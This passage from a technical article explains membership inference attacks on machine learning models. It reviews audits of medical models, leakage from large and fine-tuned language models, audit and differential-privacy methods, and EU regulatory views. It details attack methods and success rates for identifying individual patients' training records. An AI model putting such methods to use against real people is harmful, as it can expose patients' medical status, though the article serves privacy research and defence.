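Pooling all the rows into one test also hides the exposed ones. Suppose every row's score follows the same normal distribution when the row is absent from the training data, and training on a row raises its score by four standard deviations if it is among the exposed 1% and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The pooled AUC is again 0.505. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack recognises 82% of the exposed members but only 0.9% of all members.

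An auditor has to test each row against many models to find the exposed rows, because a single model gives only one score per row.

### Seven medical datasets

Knolle and colleagues, whose audit of medical models appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, did this for seven datasets.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
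| EMBED | mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | photographs of skin conditions | 16,523 | unknown |
| PTB-XL | electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

The researchers trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. They calculated each record's AUC by comparing LiRA's scores from the roughly 100 models trained on that record with its scores from the roughly 100 that were not. They then gave each patient the highest AUC among their records.

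Careless training doesn't explain the results. The researchers took several measures against overfitting and kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data. Although each model trained on only half the patients, its diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of that of published models.

When the researchers pooled all the records, LiRA's ROC curves stayed close to guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients. Knolle and colleagues conclude that pooled results are misleading even at an FPR of 0.01%. In the opening example, the attack would recognise 0.6% of members at that rate, about 60 times as many as guessing would. A reader could tell from this that some rows leak, but not how many people are exposed or who they are.

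### What taking the highest score does

A patient's score is the highest of several estimates, each with some error, so it tends to be too high. With 100 models in each group, the standard error of a record's AUC is about 0.04 when the true value is 0.5. EMBED has about 19 mammograms per patient. If none of them leaked anything, the highest of 19 independent estimates would still average about 0.57. The actual overestimate is probably smaller, because one patient's scans resemble one another and their estimates come from the same models.

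Chance can't produce near-perfect scores, however. If nothing leaked, even the highest of 360,000 independent estimates would be only about 0.69. The inflation therefore hardly matters for patients above 0.95, but it does matter when comparing patients with moderate scores, especially if one has many more records than another.

The highest score also assumes that the attacker holds the patient's most exposed record and knows which one it is. An attacker who has only an ordinary scan gets the lower AUC of that scan. An attacker who has all 19 scans but doesn't know which is the most exposed could test each one and answer "member" if any test is positive. If each test has an FPR of 0.1% and the errors are independent, the FPR for the whole patient is 1.9%.

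### Larger models and partial records

The number of highly exposed patients grew quickly when Knolle and colleagues used larger models. The table shows the share of patients in the skin dataset with an AUC of at least 0.95.

| Model | Patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small residual network | none |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
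| Vision transformer, 128 × 128 pixel images | 1 in 10 |

These models differ in more than size. The last two have the same architecture, so the final hundredfold increase came with sharper images, not a bigger architecture. The transformer that used the sharper images had also been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs. All four models used training settings tuned for the small network, so tuning the larger ones separately might have reduced their exposure.

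The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so each image is treated as a separate patient. If some people contributed several images, the measured exposure of those images may be too low, as it is for near-duplicates. In early experiments on other data, splitting by record instead of by patient led the researchers to underestimate exposure.

Exposure also rose with model size on CheXpert, though it was lower overall. Knolle and colleagues argue that some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Their view fits the theory that accurate models must memorize rare rows. But on CheXpert the transformers were less accurate at diagnosis than the residual networks, so a larger model can expose more patients without being more accurate.

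An attacker may have only part of a record. To simulate this, the researchers replaced the missing values with zeros before querying the models. In a test on the emergency records, the attacker knew 20 of the 64 values, including the patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. In another on the electrocardiograms, the attacker had one of the twelve signals. Attacks were generally less successful than with complete records, but some patients still had high scores in both tests.

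### Which patients are in the most exposed 1%

Knolle and colleagues also compared the most exposed 1% of the emergency records with all of them. In the most exposed group, the share of records from Black patients was 31% higher, the share from patients diagnosed with cancer was 18% higher, and the share from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, was 126% higher.

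The differences were larger for mammograms. Scans showing suspected cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, and scans of extremely dense breasts were about 8.5 times as common. The training labels can't explain the cancer result, because the models were trained to predict breast density and weren't given the tumour findings.

Most of the strongly overrepresented groups contributed less than 20% of a dataset's records, as the theory of rare rows predicts. But the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so other characteristics must also matter. These ratios don't measure how exposed anyone is, because every dataset has a most exposed 1%, even if an attacker could barely recognise those records.

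### Two published X-ray models

The attacks above used many models trained specifically to carry them out. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single reference model that others had already trained on X-rays from a third source. The attack needed no training and could run on an ordinary computer.

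For the CheXpert model, 25,000 CheXpert images were the members and 25,000 MIMIC-CXR images were the non-members. For the MIMIC-CXR model, the researchers swapped the two groups. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65, respectively.

Members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these figures don't show how well the attack recognises individual patients. A model may be more confident about any image from the hospital that supplied its training data, including images it never saw. Separating the two effects would have required non-members from the same hospital. The researchers acknowledge the difference between the groups, but point out that a real attacker would often face one too. This is true, but the attacker might then learn only where the patient had been treated.

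### Patients' later records

A hospital's model may help to diagnose returning patients whose data was used to train it years earlier. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, tested whether training on a patient's old records changes a model's predictions for new ones. They divided patients' records into earlier and later sets, then trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For each later record, they compared the predictions of the 100 models trained on that patient's earlier records with those of the 100 models trained without them.

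This leave-one-out study removed all of a patient's records together and queried the models with inputs that differed from every training row. It covered two collections of electrocardiograms, one of chest X-rays and the MIMIC-IV-ED emergency records. As a check, the researchers divided the models into two groups at random and found no record with a significant difference between the groups.

In every dataset, training on a patient's earlier records changed the predictions for some of their later ones. The changes were small on average, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. They became rarer and smaller with time, but in a collection of 10 million electrocardiograms, the researchers still detected some more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. An attacker therefore doesn't always need the exact training row to detect its influence.

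The changes moved predictions towards the patient's earlier state of health. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it. When their health had not changed, those models were more accurate. Knolle and colleagues describe the number of missed diagnoses as modest. They counted only later records on which they had already detected a change, and they split the data so that the later records would contain many new conditions. The experiment therefore shows that the effect exists, but not how often it would cause a missed diagnosis in practice.

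### Three models with similar accuracy

Knolle and colleagues repeated the test for the emergency records with three kinds of model. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, and a tabular network is a neural network for tables. Diagnostic AUC measures how well the models predicted outcomes for new patients, such as whether they would need a hospital bed.

| | Random forest | Tabular network | Logistic regression |
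|---|---|---|---|
| Training records with a significant change | 93.53% | 3.61% | 0.77% |
| Later records with a significant change | 2.25% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Largest change on a later record, percentage points | 16.7 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Diagnostic AUC | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.825 |

The forest and the network were equally accurate, but the forest's predictions changed for about 26 times as many training records. Much of this difference probably comes from how forests store data. A leaf in this forest could hold as few as four records, so one record could supply a quarter of the leaf's prediction. Averaging over 100 trees also makes a forest's predictions vary little between training runs, so small changes are easier to detect.

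A statistically significant change can be tiny. Suppose a patient's predicted risk varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and including the patient raises it by 0.3 points on average, a change a doctor would not notice. With 100 models in each group, the difference between the averages is more than four standard errors, so it is clearly significant. But an attacker sees only one model, so the AUC for that patient is just 0.66. The figure of 93.53% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could recognise 93.53% of the patients.

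The percentages also aren't quite comparable between models. The researchers corrected for testing many records at once with a method whose cutoff becomes more lenient as more records pass. To pass, a record needed a p-value of about 0.047 or less for the forest, but about 0.0004 or less for logistic regression. In a simple comparison of averages, a record with an AUC of about 0.58 could pass the forest's cutoff, while the logistic regression cutoff would require about 0.64. The sizes of the changes on later records don't depend on the cutoff, and they put the three models in the same order as the percentages do.

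Differential privacy reduced the changes, but how much depended on whether the guarantee covered records or patients. On the electrocardiograms, a substantial share of later records still changed significantly with a guarantee of ε = 1 per record. To guarantee privacy per patient, the researchers kept only each patient's latest training record. At most two later records then changed significantly, even at ε = 1,000, which is too high for the formal guarantee to be meaningful. At that setting, 74,070 training records in one collection still changed significantly. A model can therefore retain a row without carrying much of it over to similar cases.

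### A model that generates medical histories

Health-record foundation models are large models that learn to continue a patient's history, written as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, tests and drugs. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) proposed six tests for these models and applied them to EHRMamba2, which was trained on the public MIMIC-IV dataset.

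One test prompts the model with part of a patient's history, leaving out any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and measures how often the generated continuation includes that condition. The table shows the AUC for three groups of conditions.

| | Age only | First 10 codes | First 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
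| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The model's guesses improve with more context, but medical knowledge alone would improve them too. The model often predicted HIV for one patient whose history included a very low count of a type of immune cell. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that this is reasonable because such counts are common in people with HIV. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old whose short record mentioned only falls and a brief emergency visit, because the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations.

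To distinguish memory from inference, they changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction changed. A sudden drop at a slightly different age would suggest that the model had memorised a particular patient. In the two examples they discuss, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model relied on general patterns. A gradual change over a wider range of ages is harder to interpret, since the risk of many conditions depends on age. It would be more direct to run the same prompts for comparable patients outside the training data, as the study of clinical notes described earlier did.

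A membership test found slightly higher scores for training patients than for others, but the difference was not significant. The test used no reference models, so it may have missed leakage that a stronger attack would find. Another test, which predicted sensitive conditions from the model's internal representation of a history, reached an AUC of only about 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the model predicts a condition from 50 codes with an AUC of about 0.74. Its representation of those codes should contain some of the same information, so the test may have been too weak to find it.

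### When dates give the answer away

Researchers disagreed for years about whether membership inference works on language models at all, partly because many of them tested it on flawed data. Developers rarely publish the training data of large models, so researchers had to guess which texts were members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as members and articles written after the start of 2023 as non-members. Anyone can therefore tell that an article mentioning an event in 2022 is a non-member without querying the model.

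In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how badly this distorts results. A classifier that only counted the words in each article, and never saw the language model, recognised 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at an FPR of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed for the benchmark. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) had already traced earlier successes to such differences in dates. They tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and most did barely better than guessing.

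Using a model's official validation data as non-members avoids the difference in dates but can introduce other differences. Validation texts often overlap with training texts, so some researchers removed the overlapping ones, which changed the non-members without changing the members in the same way. On some datasets built like this, a classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC of 0.86 in telling members from non-members.

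Wang and colleagues found a cleaner method for models whose developers publish the order of the training data and saved copies of the model from partway through training. It compares texts used just before a saved copy with texts due just after it. Both groups come from the same population because the developer shuffled the texts. Word-counting classifiers could not tell the groups apart. Neither could six published attacks, whose AUCs on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters were between 0.487 and 0.513. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error was about 0.013, so a true AUC of 0.52 could have gone unnoticed. None of the six attacks involved training reference models.

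### Thousands of language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether a stronger attack would succeed. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack. They chose members and non-members at random from the same collection, so dates could not distinguish the two groups.

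The table shows the AUC after ordinary training, in which the model sees each text once and larger models train on more text.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the failure of simpler attacks doesn't mean the models retained nothing. But its AUC never reached 0.7, and going from 128 to 256 reference models hardly raised it. Hayes and colleagues expected similar results at every model size and did not establish why the AUC rose and fell. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones consistently leaked more.

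Training on the same text more than once made the attack more successful on average. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the training data, and 0.744 when the model was instead trained twice on half of the data. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last. But at the very lowest false positive rates, where only the attack's most confident answers count, it sometimes recognised fewer members after more passes.

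The amount of training data had a less regular effect. For models with 140 million parameters trained for one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 with far fewer or far more.

Texts the model saw late in training were easier to recognise than those it saw early, and the most exposed texts tended to be long. But results for individual texts were unstable. Across training runs with different random seeds, the chance of recognising a given training text had an average standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. For many texts this chance was close to 50%, so the attack's result could easily change from one run to the next.

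### Recognising a text and reproducing it

Hayes and colleagues tested whether a successful membership attack on a text is a sign that the model could reproduce it. They used the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly labelled as training data for a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 really were in the training data. For each text, they gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

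None of the 713 passages was practically extractable. Even the easiest would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it once. The researchers found no correlation between how easily an attacker could recognise a passage and how easily the model would reproduce it.

The two attacks depend on different quantities. Suppose training on a text raises the probability of a passage in it from 1 in 10⁴⁰ to 1 in 10³⁵. The passage is now 100,000 times as likely, which could be strong evidence of membership, but the model will never produce it in practice. A model may also reproduce a common software licence word for word because it was trained on thousands of copies, but nobody could tell whether any particular copy was in the training data.

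This experiment used a small model trained on each text once. Its results don't contradict the extraction of training text from much larger production models, which may have been trained on some passages many times.

The other 287 of the 1,000 texts were not in the training data, so even LiRA's most confident answers were wrong 29% of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong about 50% of the time, because half of the texts tested were members. On the medical models, by contrast, an attacker could recognise a few patients almost without error. Some of LiRA's wrong answers may have come from estimating each text's distributions inaccurately, since it used only 128 models to do so.

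### A near leave-one-out test on an official training run

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to a true leave-one-out test on a model that people use. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a second stage. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the exact order of the data. The researchers repeated the second stage in that order but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched for length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen by coin toss. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on none of the paired documents.

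Across 4,832 pairs of documents not previously used to train the model, a single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2.2% on average. In 85.4% of pairs, the document included in training gained more than its partner. The attack had an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. A version that accounted for differences in the scores' precision identified 8.8%.

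These results are close to the best case for this kind of attack, because no outsider would have the official model's twin. The AUC was still 0.745 when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order. It was 0.603 when the only comparison model was the public version saved before the second stage, and the best attack without any comparison model reached 0.566.

The attack was limited because the effect of training varied greatly between documents and because documents that were never included also became more likely. The added text was mostly scientific papers from arXiv, and arXiv papers outside the training data became about 4.2% more likely per token. Being in the training data added only another 2.3%. An attacker who ignores this could mistake any arXiv paper for one in the training data. One test compared 13 arXiv papers with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer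 site. None were in the training data, but the test wrongly indicated training on the papers more than 99.9% of the time. The experiment also changed thousands of documents at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single one.

Exposure differed widely between types of document. With a separate threshold for each type, the attack recognised 52% of StackExchange posts at an FPR of 1%, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Training had raised the probability of both by similar amounts, but the posts were easier to recognise because their scores varied less. With enough documents, an attacker can average out much of this variation. An attacker who has suitable non-members for comparison can use 13 matched pairs to get an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data.

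Repeating a document made it much easier to recognise, as the results for arXiv papers show.

| Copies in the training data | Average rise in log-probability per token | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

Each rate for repeated documents comes from only about 100 pairs, so these rates are rough. The average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, the most tested.

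The effect of each document on the model also faded as training continued. Documents used in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, while those from the last few thousand steps kept about 82%. Yet early and late documents were about equally easy to recognise in the finished model. The step size fell steadily to zero during this stage, so late documents had a smaller effect to begin with. In the models of Hayes and colleagues, late texts were easier to recognise, so the order of the data doesn't have the same effect in every training run.

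Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions. After Banaei and colleagues applied the official version of this training, 89% of the average effect remained, though the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Organisations often fine-tune a published language model on their own documents. The dataset is usually small and the model may see it several times, so each row has more influence. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) measured the resulting leakage with a new attack that compares the fine-tuned model with the original.

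The attack uses only tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training on a text can change little when the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.95, but if the probability is 0.05, each training step raises it strongly, even if another token remains more likely. The attack adds up the increases in log-probability at these tokens and divides the sum by the total of the decreases. It queries each of the two models once and requires no training.

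The researchers fine-tuned three models in two ways on news articles from the XSum dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

| Model | Full: AUC | Full: TPR at 1% FPR | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
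| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

After full fine-tuning, the attack recognised nearly all the members with few false alarms. Almost every row is exposed, so the average is not misleading here. The results differ sharply from those for texts that appear once in training among billions of others, so a low score for a model's original training data does not show that data later used to fine-tune it is safe.

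LoRA leaked much less, but the protection was uneven. On another set of news texts, AG News, the attack recognised 46.7% of members at the same false positive rate after LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-2. The researchers tried only one LoRA setting on these models, and leakage depends on the setting. *JUMP* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. As the number of added parameters grew, the AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.675, compared with 0.938 for full fine-tuning. Models with fewer added parameters leaked less, but they had also learned less, since they were worse at reconstructing new texts.

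Larger models are vulnerable too. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.774 for an attack on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using the Asclepius dataset. At an FPR of 1%, that attack recognised 6.6% of members. An older attack, which compares the text's probability under two models, recognised 12.2% despite its lower AUC.

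## What a low measured leakage does and does not establish

Suppose a hospital runs several membership attacks on its model and none does better than guessing. This shows that those attacks failed on the rows the hospital tested, but a better attack might still succeed. Stronger claims need other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What could overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An audit, in which someone runs attacks | No attack tried so far has succeeded | A better attack, or a test of more rows |
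| A proof that assumes the attacker doesn't know the other rows | No attacker with that little knowledge can exceed a stated success rate | An attacker who knows more |
| A DP proof | No attacker at all can exceed a stated success rate | A mistake in the proof or the software |

A proof can also assume that the attacker has a limited goal instead of limited knowledge. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2024) proposes a guarantee against membership inference alone, which sometimes needs less noise than DP. DP's limit holds whatever the attacker knows or can compute, but it is only useful if ε is small. At ε = 8, a DP proof doesn't rule out an almost perfect attack, so an audit may give a developer more information about the attacks people can actually run.

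### Why attack results are lower limits

A successful attack proves that a model leaks at least as much as the attack found. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, LiRA recognised 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is 84 times the false positive rate, so if δ = 0, any procedure that produces those rates in the long run must have an ε of at least ln 84, or about 4.4. An attack that does no better than guessing only shows that ε is at least zero, which is true of every procedure. On the same data, a single loss threshold recognised 0.0% of members at that false positive rate, so an auditor who had tried only the loss threshold would have missed the leak.

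Auditors can also miss exposed rows by chance. If one row in 10,000 is exposed, an auditor who tests 1,000 random rows has a 90% chance of testing none of the exposed ones.

### Attackers who don't know the other rows

Suppose a clinic publishes the exact average blood pressure of 10,000 patients, one of whom is two standard deviations above the population mean. Including that patient raises the average by 0.0002 standard deviations, but the average varies by about 0.01 depending on who the other patients are. An attacker who knows only the population can therefore detect the patient's inclusion with an AUC of about 0.506, while one who knows the other 9,999 values can calculate the patient's blood pressure exactly.

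Lowy and colleagues use this kind of ignorance to explain why DP with a large ε often defeats real attacks. In their definition, practical membership privacy, the attacker knows 2n rows and that the developer trained on a random half of them, but not which half. The definition uses the same inequality as DP, except that the probabilities also cover the random choice of rows. For one standard DP method and certain populations, they find that an ε of 7.5 under DP becomes 0.1 under the new definition. If a row is equally likely to have been included or left out, these values limit an attacker's accuracy to 99.9% when the attacker knows every other training row and 52.5% when the attacker knows only the larger set.

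Their simulations show that the benefit varies. In one, where the method chose a typical value for six training rows, ε was 28.5 under ordinary DP. It fell to 5 when they considered only datasets drawn from 12 specific rows, and to 2.14 when they also assumed the attacker didn't know which six the method had used. At 2.14, an attacker could still be right 89% of the time. In another simulation, which released the average of 100 rows, ε fell from more than 10 to less than 0.9. But δ was 0.01, or 1/n, which is large enough to allow a procedure that publishes one random row in full.

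Lowy and colleagues prove that a procedure can protect against these less informed attackers without satisfying DP for any finite ε. In one of their examples, with six training rows, such an attacker could be right at most 52% of the time. An ordinary model could therefore protect most people well, but nobody has proved such a limit for ordinary neural networks. Lowy and colleagues analysed methods that add noise, so their figures don't apply directly to ordinary training.

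Three conditions usually limit leakage from ordinary models. When there are many training rows, each row changes the model less. When training makes few passes through the data, the model has less opportunity to fit individual rows. When attackers don't know the other rows, they can't easily separate one row's effect from the rest. A company that fine-tunes a language model on 500 letters for ten passes loses the first two protections, and it also loses the third if the attacker is a former employee with a copy of most of the letters. Lowy and colleagues warn that an attacker's uncertainty can also shrink as organisations release more information, and they don't recommend their definition as a substitute for DP.

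### Audits without reference models

Training dozens of reference models is too expensive for many developers. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, predict LiRA's success from a single model's losses on its training rows and on held-out rows.

For image classifiers, the developer finds the loss that only 0.1% of training rows exceed, then measures the share of held-out rows above it. If that share is 20%, many rows are hard to predict unless the model trained on them. Since almost no training row has a loss that high, training must have sharply reduced the loss on about 20% of the training rows. These are the rows LiRA recognises best.

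Across ten network designs and four datasets, this method predicted LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The error was 4.6 points for a prediction based on RMIA with two reference models, and 8.6 points for one based on the gap between training and test accuracy. The method's error rose to 6.4 points on a dataset not used to fit it.

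The high-loss rows are less informative for language models, whose losses on members and non-members have similar distributions, so Dodd and colleagues use the AUC of a simple loss threshold for these models. This AUC predicted LiRA's true positive rate with a typical error of 1.8 points across five GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters. Running LiRA on eight Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they predicted RMIA's true positive rate instead, with a typical error of 2.4 points.

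These estimates are useful for comparing many versions of a model during development, but they are too coarse to show that a model is safe. On the CIFAR-10 models with strong measures against overfitting described earlier, LiRA recognised 2.7% of members, which is less than the estimates' typical error. The estimates also pool all rows, so they can't identify the exposed ones, as scores such as the one based on a network's last layer are meant to do. Dodd and colleagues describe LiRA as estimating an upper bound on a model's privacy risk, which is true only if no better attack exists.

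### Publishing a risk score for each row

If a developer tells people how exposed their own rows are, the scores can reveal information about other people, because each row's score depends on the whole dataset. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, show how disclosing these scores can undo the protection of added noise.

Suppose 37 patients in a dataset have HIV. The data holder adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the count and publishes 41.3. A woman with HIV knows that she isn't in the dataset, and that including her would have raised the true count by one. The data holder tells her the privacy loss that she would have from this particular result, which is

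loss = |2 × published count − 2 × true count − 1| / (2 × 5²) = 0.152.

Solving for the true count gives 40.8 ± 3.8, so it is either 37 or 44.6. A count must be a whole number, so she knows it is exactly 37, which the noise was meant to hide.

Redberg and Wang's solution is to publish a noise-protected formula that people can apply to their own data to get an upper estimate of their privacy loss. They developed it for models trained with a particular DP method. A developer who trained a model without DP has no such formula, and publishing exact scores could leak more information. For example, because of the onion effect, a patient whose score rises sharply after the model is retrained might infer that someone similar has left the dataset.

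### The case that researchers overstate the risk

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that privacy attacks are much less effective in practice than the literature suggests, and that differential privacy may often be unnecessary. Differential privacy can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

His first argument is that people can plausibly deny membership. Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's row was in the training data. She finds that it contains a row with Neil's age, sex and job, but that row could belong to someone else who shares them. She could rule this out only if the data covered the whole population, in which case she would already know Neil was in it.

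This works when the attacker knows only a few common facts. In most of the tests described earlier, the attacker had the complete row, such as a mammogram, which nobody else shares, so any remaining doubt comes from the attack's errors. A strong attack can succeed even when developers train on a sample of the available people, which Domingo-Ferrer suggests as a way to preserve deniability. If a hospital trains on a random half of its patients, the attack can still be right about 99.9% of the time when it flags someone, as in the earlier calculation.

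Data that covers a whole population can also reveal something new, as in the earlier example of a town's cancer patients. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a disease if everyone in the training data has it. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that learning that someone belonged to a disease cohort can itself cause harm.

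Deniability is stronger when the training data contains something very similar to the row. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found that similar rows get similar membership scores, so a developer accused of using a row could produce any number of similar non-members that the attack wrongly flags. The false positives on near-duplicate news articles described earlier support this argument for texts that circulate in many versions, but it gives little protection to a patient whose scan is unlike any other.

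Domingo-Ferrer also argues that people who match on everything the attacker knows usually differ in what the attacker wants to learn. If three rows match Neil's age, sex and job but contain different incomes, Alice can't tell which income is his.

How much this protects Neil depends on how many details Alice has. In a city of a million people, about 17 share any given sex and date of birth, if births are spread evenly over 80 years. If Alice also knows which of 100 equally populated postcodes Neil lives in, usually only one person matches. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study of clinical notes, prompts with a patient's name, date of birth and visit details revealed much more about training patients than about others, while prompts with only demographic details did not. The argument therefore holds only when the attacker knows too little to single out one person.

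*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that attacks become contrived if they assume the attacker knows too much. However, relatives, employers and insurers often have detailed information about a person. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that even social media posts can be highly distinctive, but they also concede that data breaches are often an easier way to obtain medical records than attacking a model.

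The third argument is that no published attack works reliably and with few resources against a good model. It rests on the same review, which assessed 13 black-box attacks on classifiers, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

| Condition | The review's threshold | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| The target generalises well | Training accuracy at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
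| The target is competitive | Test accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| The attack is reliable | At least 95% of positive answers correct when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 combinations |
| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model, and no other high costs | 5 of 13 attacks |

No combination of attack and target model met all four conditions. However, the first two conditions, on generalisation and accuracy, describe the models that researchers chose to attack, so a target's failure to meet them doesn't show that the attack would fail on a better model. In LiRA's test on CIFAR-10, the attack was reliable and the target narrowly met the condition on generalisation. The combination failed because the target's accuracy was 90%, compared with 99.5% for the best known model, and because LiRA needs many reference models.

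The audit of medical models by Knolle and colleagues shows that models with near-standard diagnostic performance can expose a few patients almost completely. The audit used 200 models per dataset, so it would fail the review's test of how much computation an attack needs. But the review measures that computation relative to training the target, which can itself take little. Training all 256 of LiRA's CIFAR-10 models would take about 26 hours, while most attackers could not train even two extra copies of a large language model.

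The review doesn't cover language models, and Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that they are far more vulnerable after fine-tuning. The attack by Ilić and colleagues needs no extra training and recognised 99% of the members of a fully fine-tuned Llama-2's fine-tuning data, at a false positive rate of 1%. Those rates don't show whether the attack would pass the review's reliability test. If 10% of candidates are members, only 92% of its positive answers would be correct at that false positive rate, even if it recognised every member.

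The third argument therefore correctly describes most published experiments, and cost does protect large models from many attackers. But the argument doesn't show that reliable attacks on good models are impossible.

Domingo-Ferrer also doubts that attackers can reconstruct whole rows. Guessing every possible row is infeasible, and he says gradient-based methods require access to the training process. But the search by Haim and colleagues needs only the finished parameters, although it has worked only on small training sets. Domingo-Ferrer is still right that an outsider can't easily confirm a reconstruction.

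### When regulators consider a model anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national data protection authorities, said in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that anyone could extract training data about a person from it directly, or obtain such data through queries, must be "insignificant".

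This must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. But authorities consider only the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use, given the cost, time, available technology and what else they could find out. The test is therefore closest to the claim that no realistic attacker can succeed. The EDPB accepts evidence that a model resists current attacks as part of a developer's case. It also tells authorities to consider direct access to the model and people who might obtain it unintentionally, so testing only black-box attacks may not be enough.

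According to the opinion, most models will probably need a thorough assessment. It doesn't go as far as Domingo-Ferrer, who says that EU rules implicitly treat releasing a model as comparable to releasing its training data.

In July 2026, the EDPB published a draft update of its general advice, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, data counts as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person from it. Data that fails any of these criteria needs further analysis. A "record" in the draft means everything known to relate to one person, so a test of single rows could miss part of what the draft covers.

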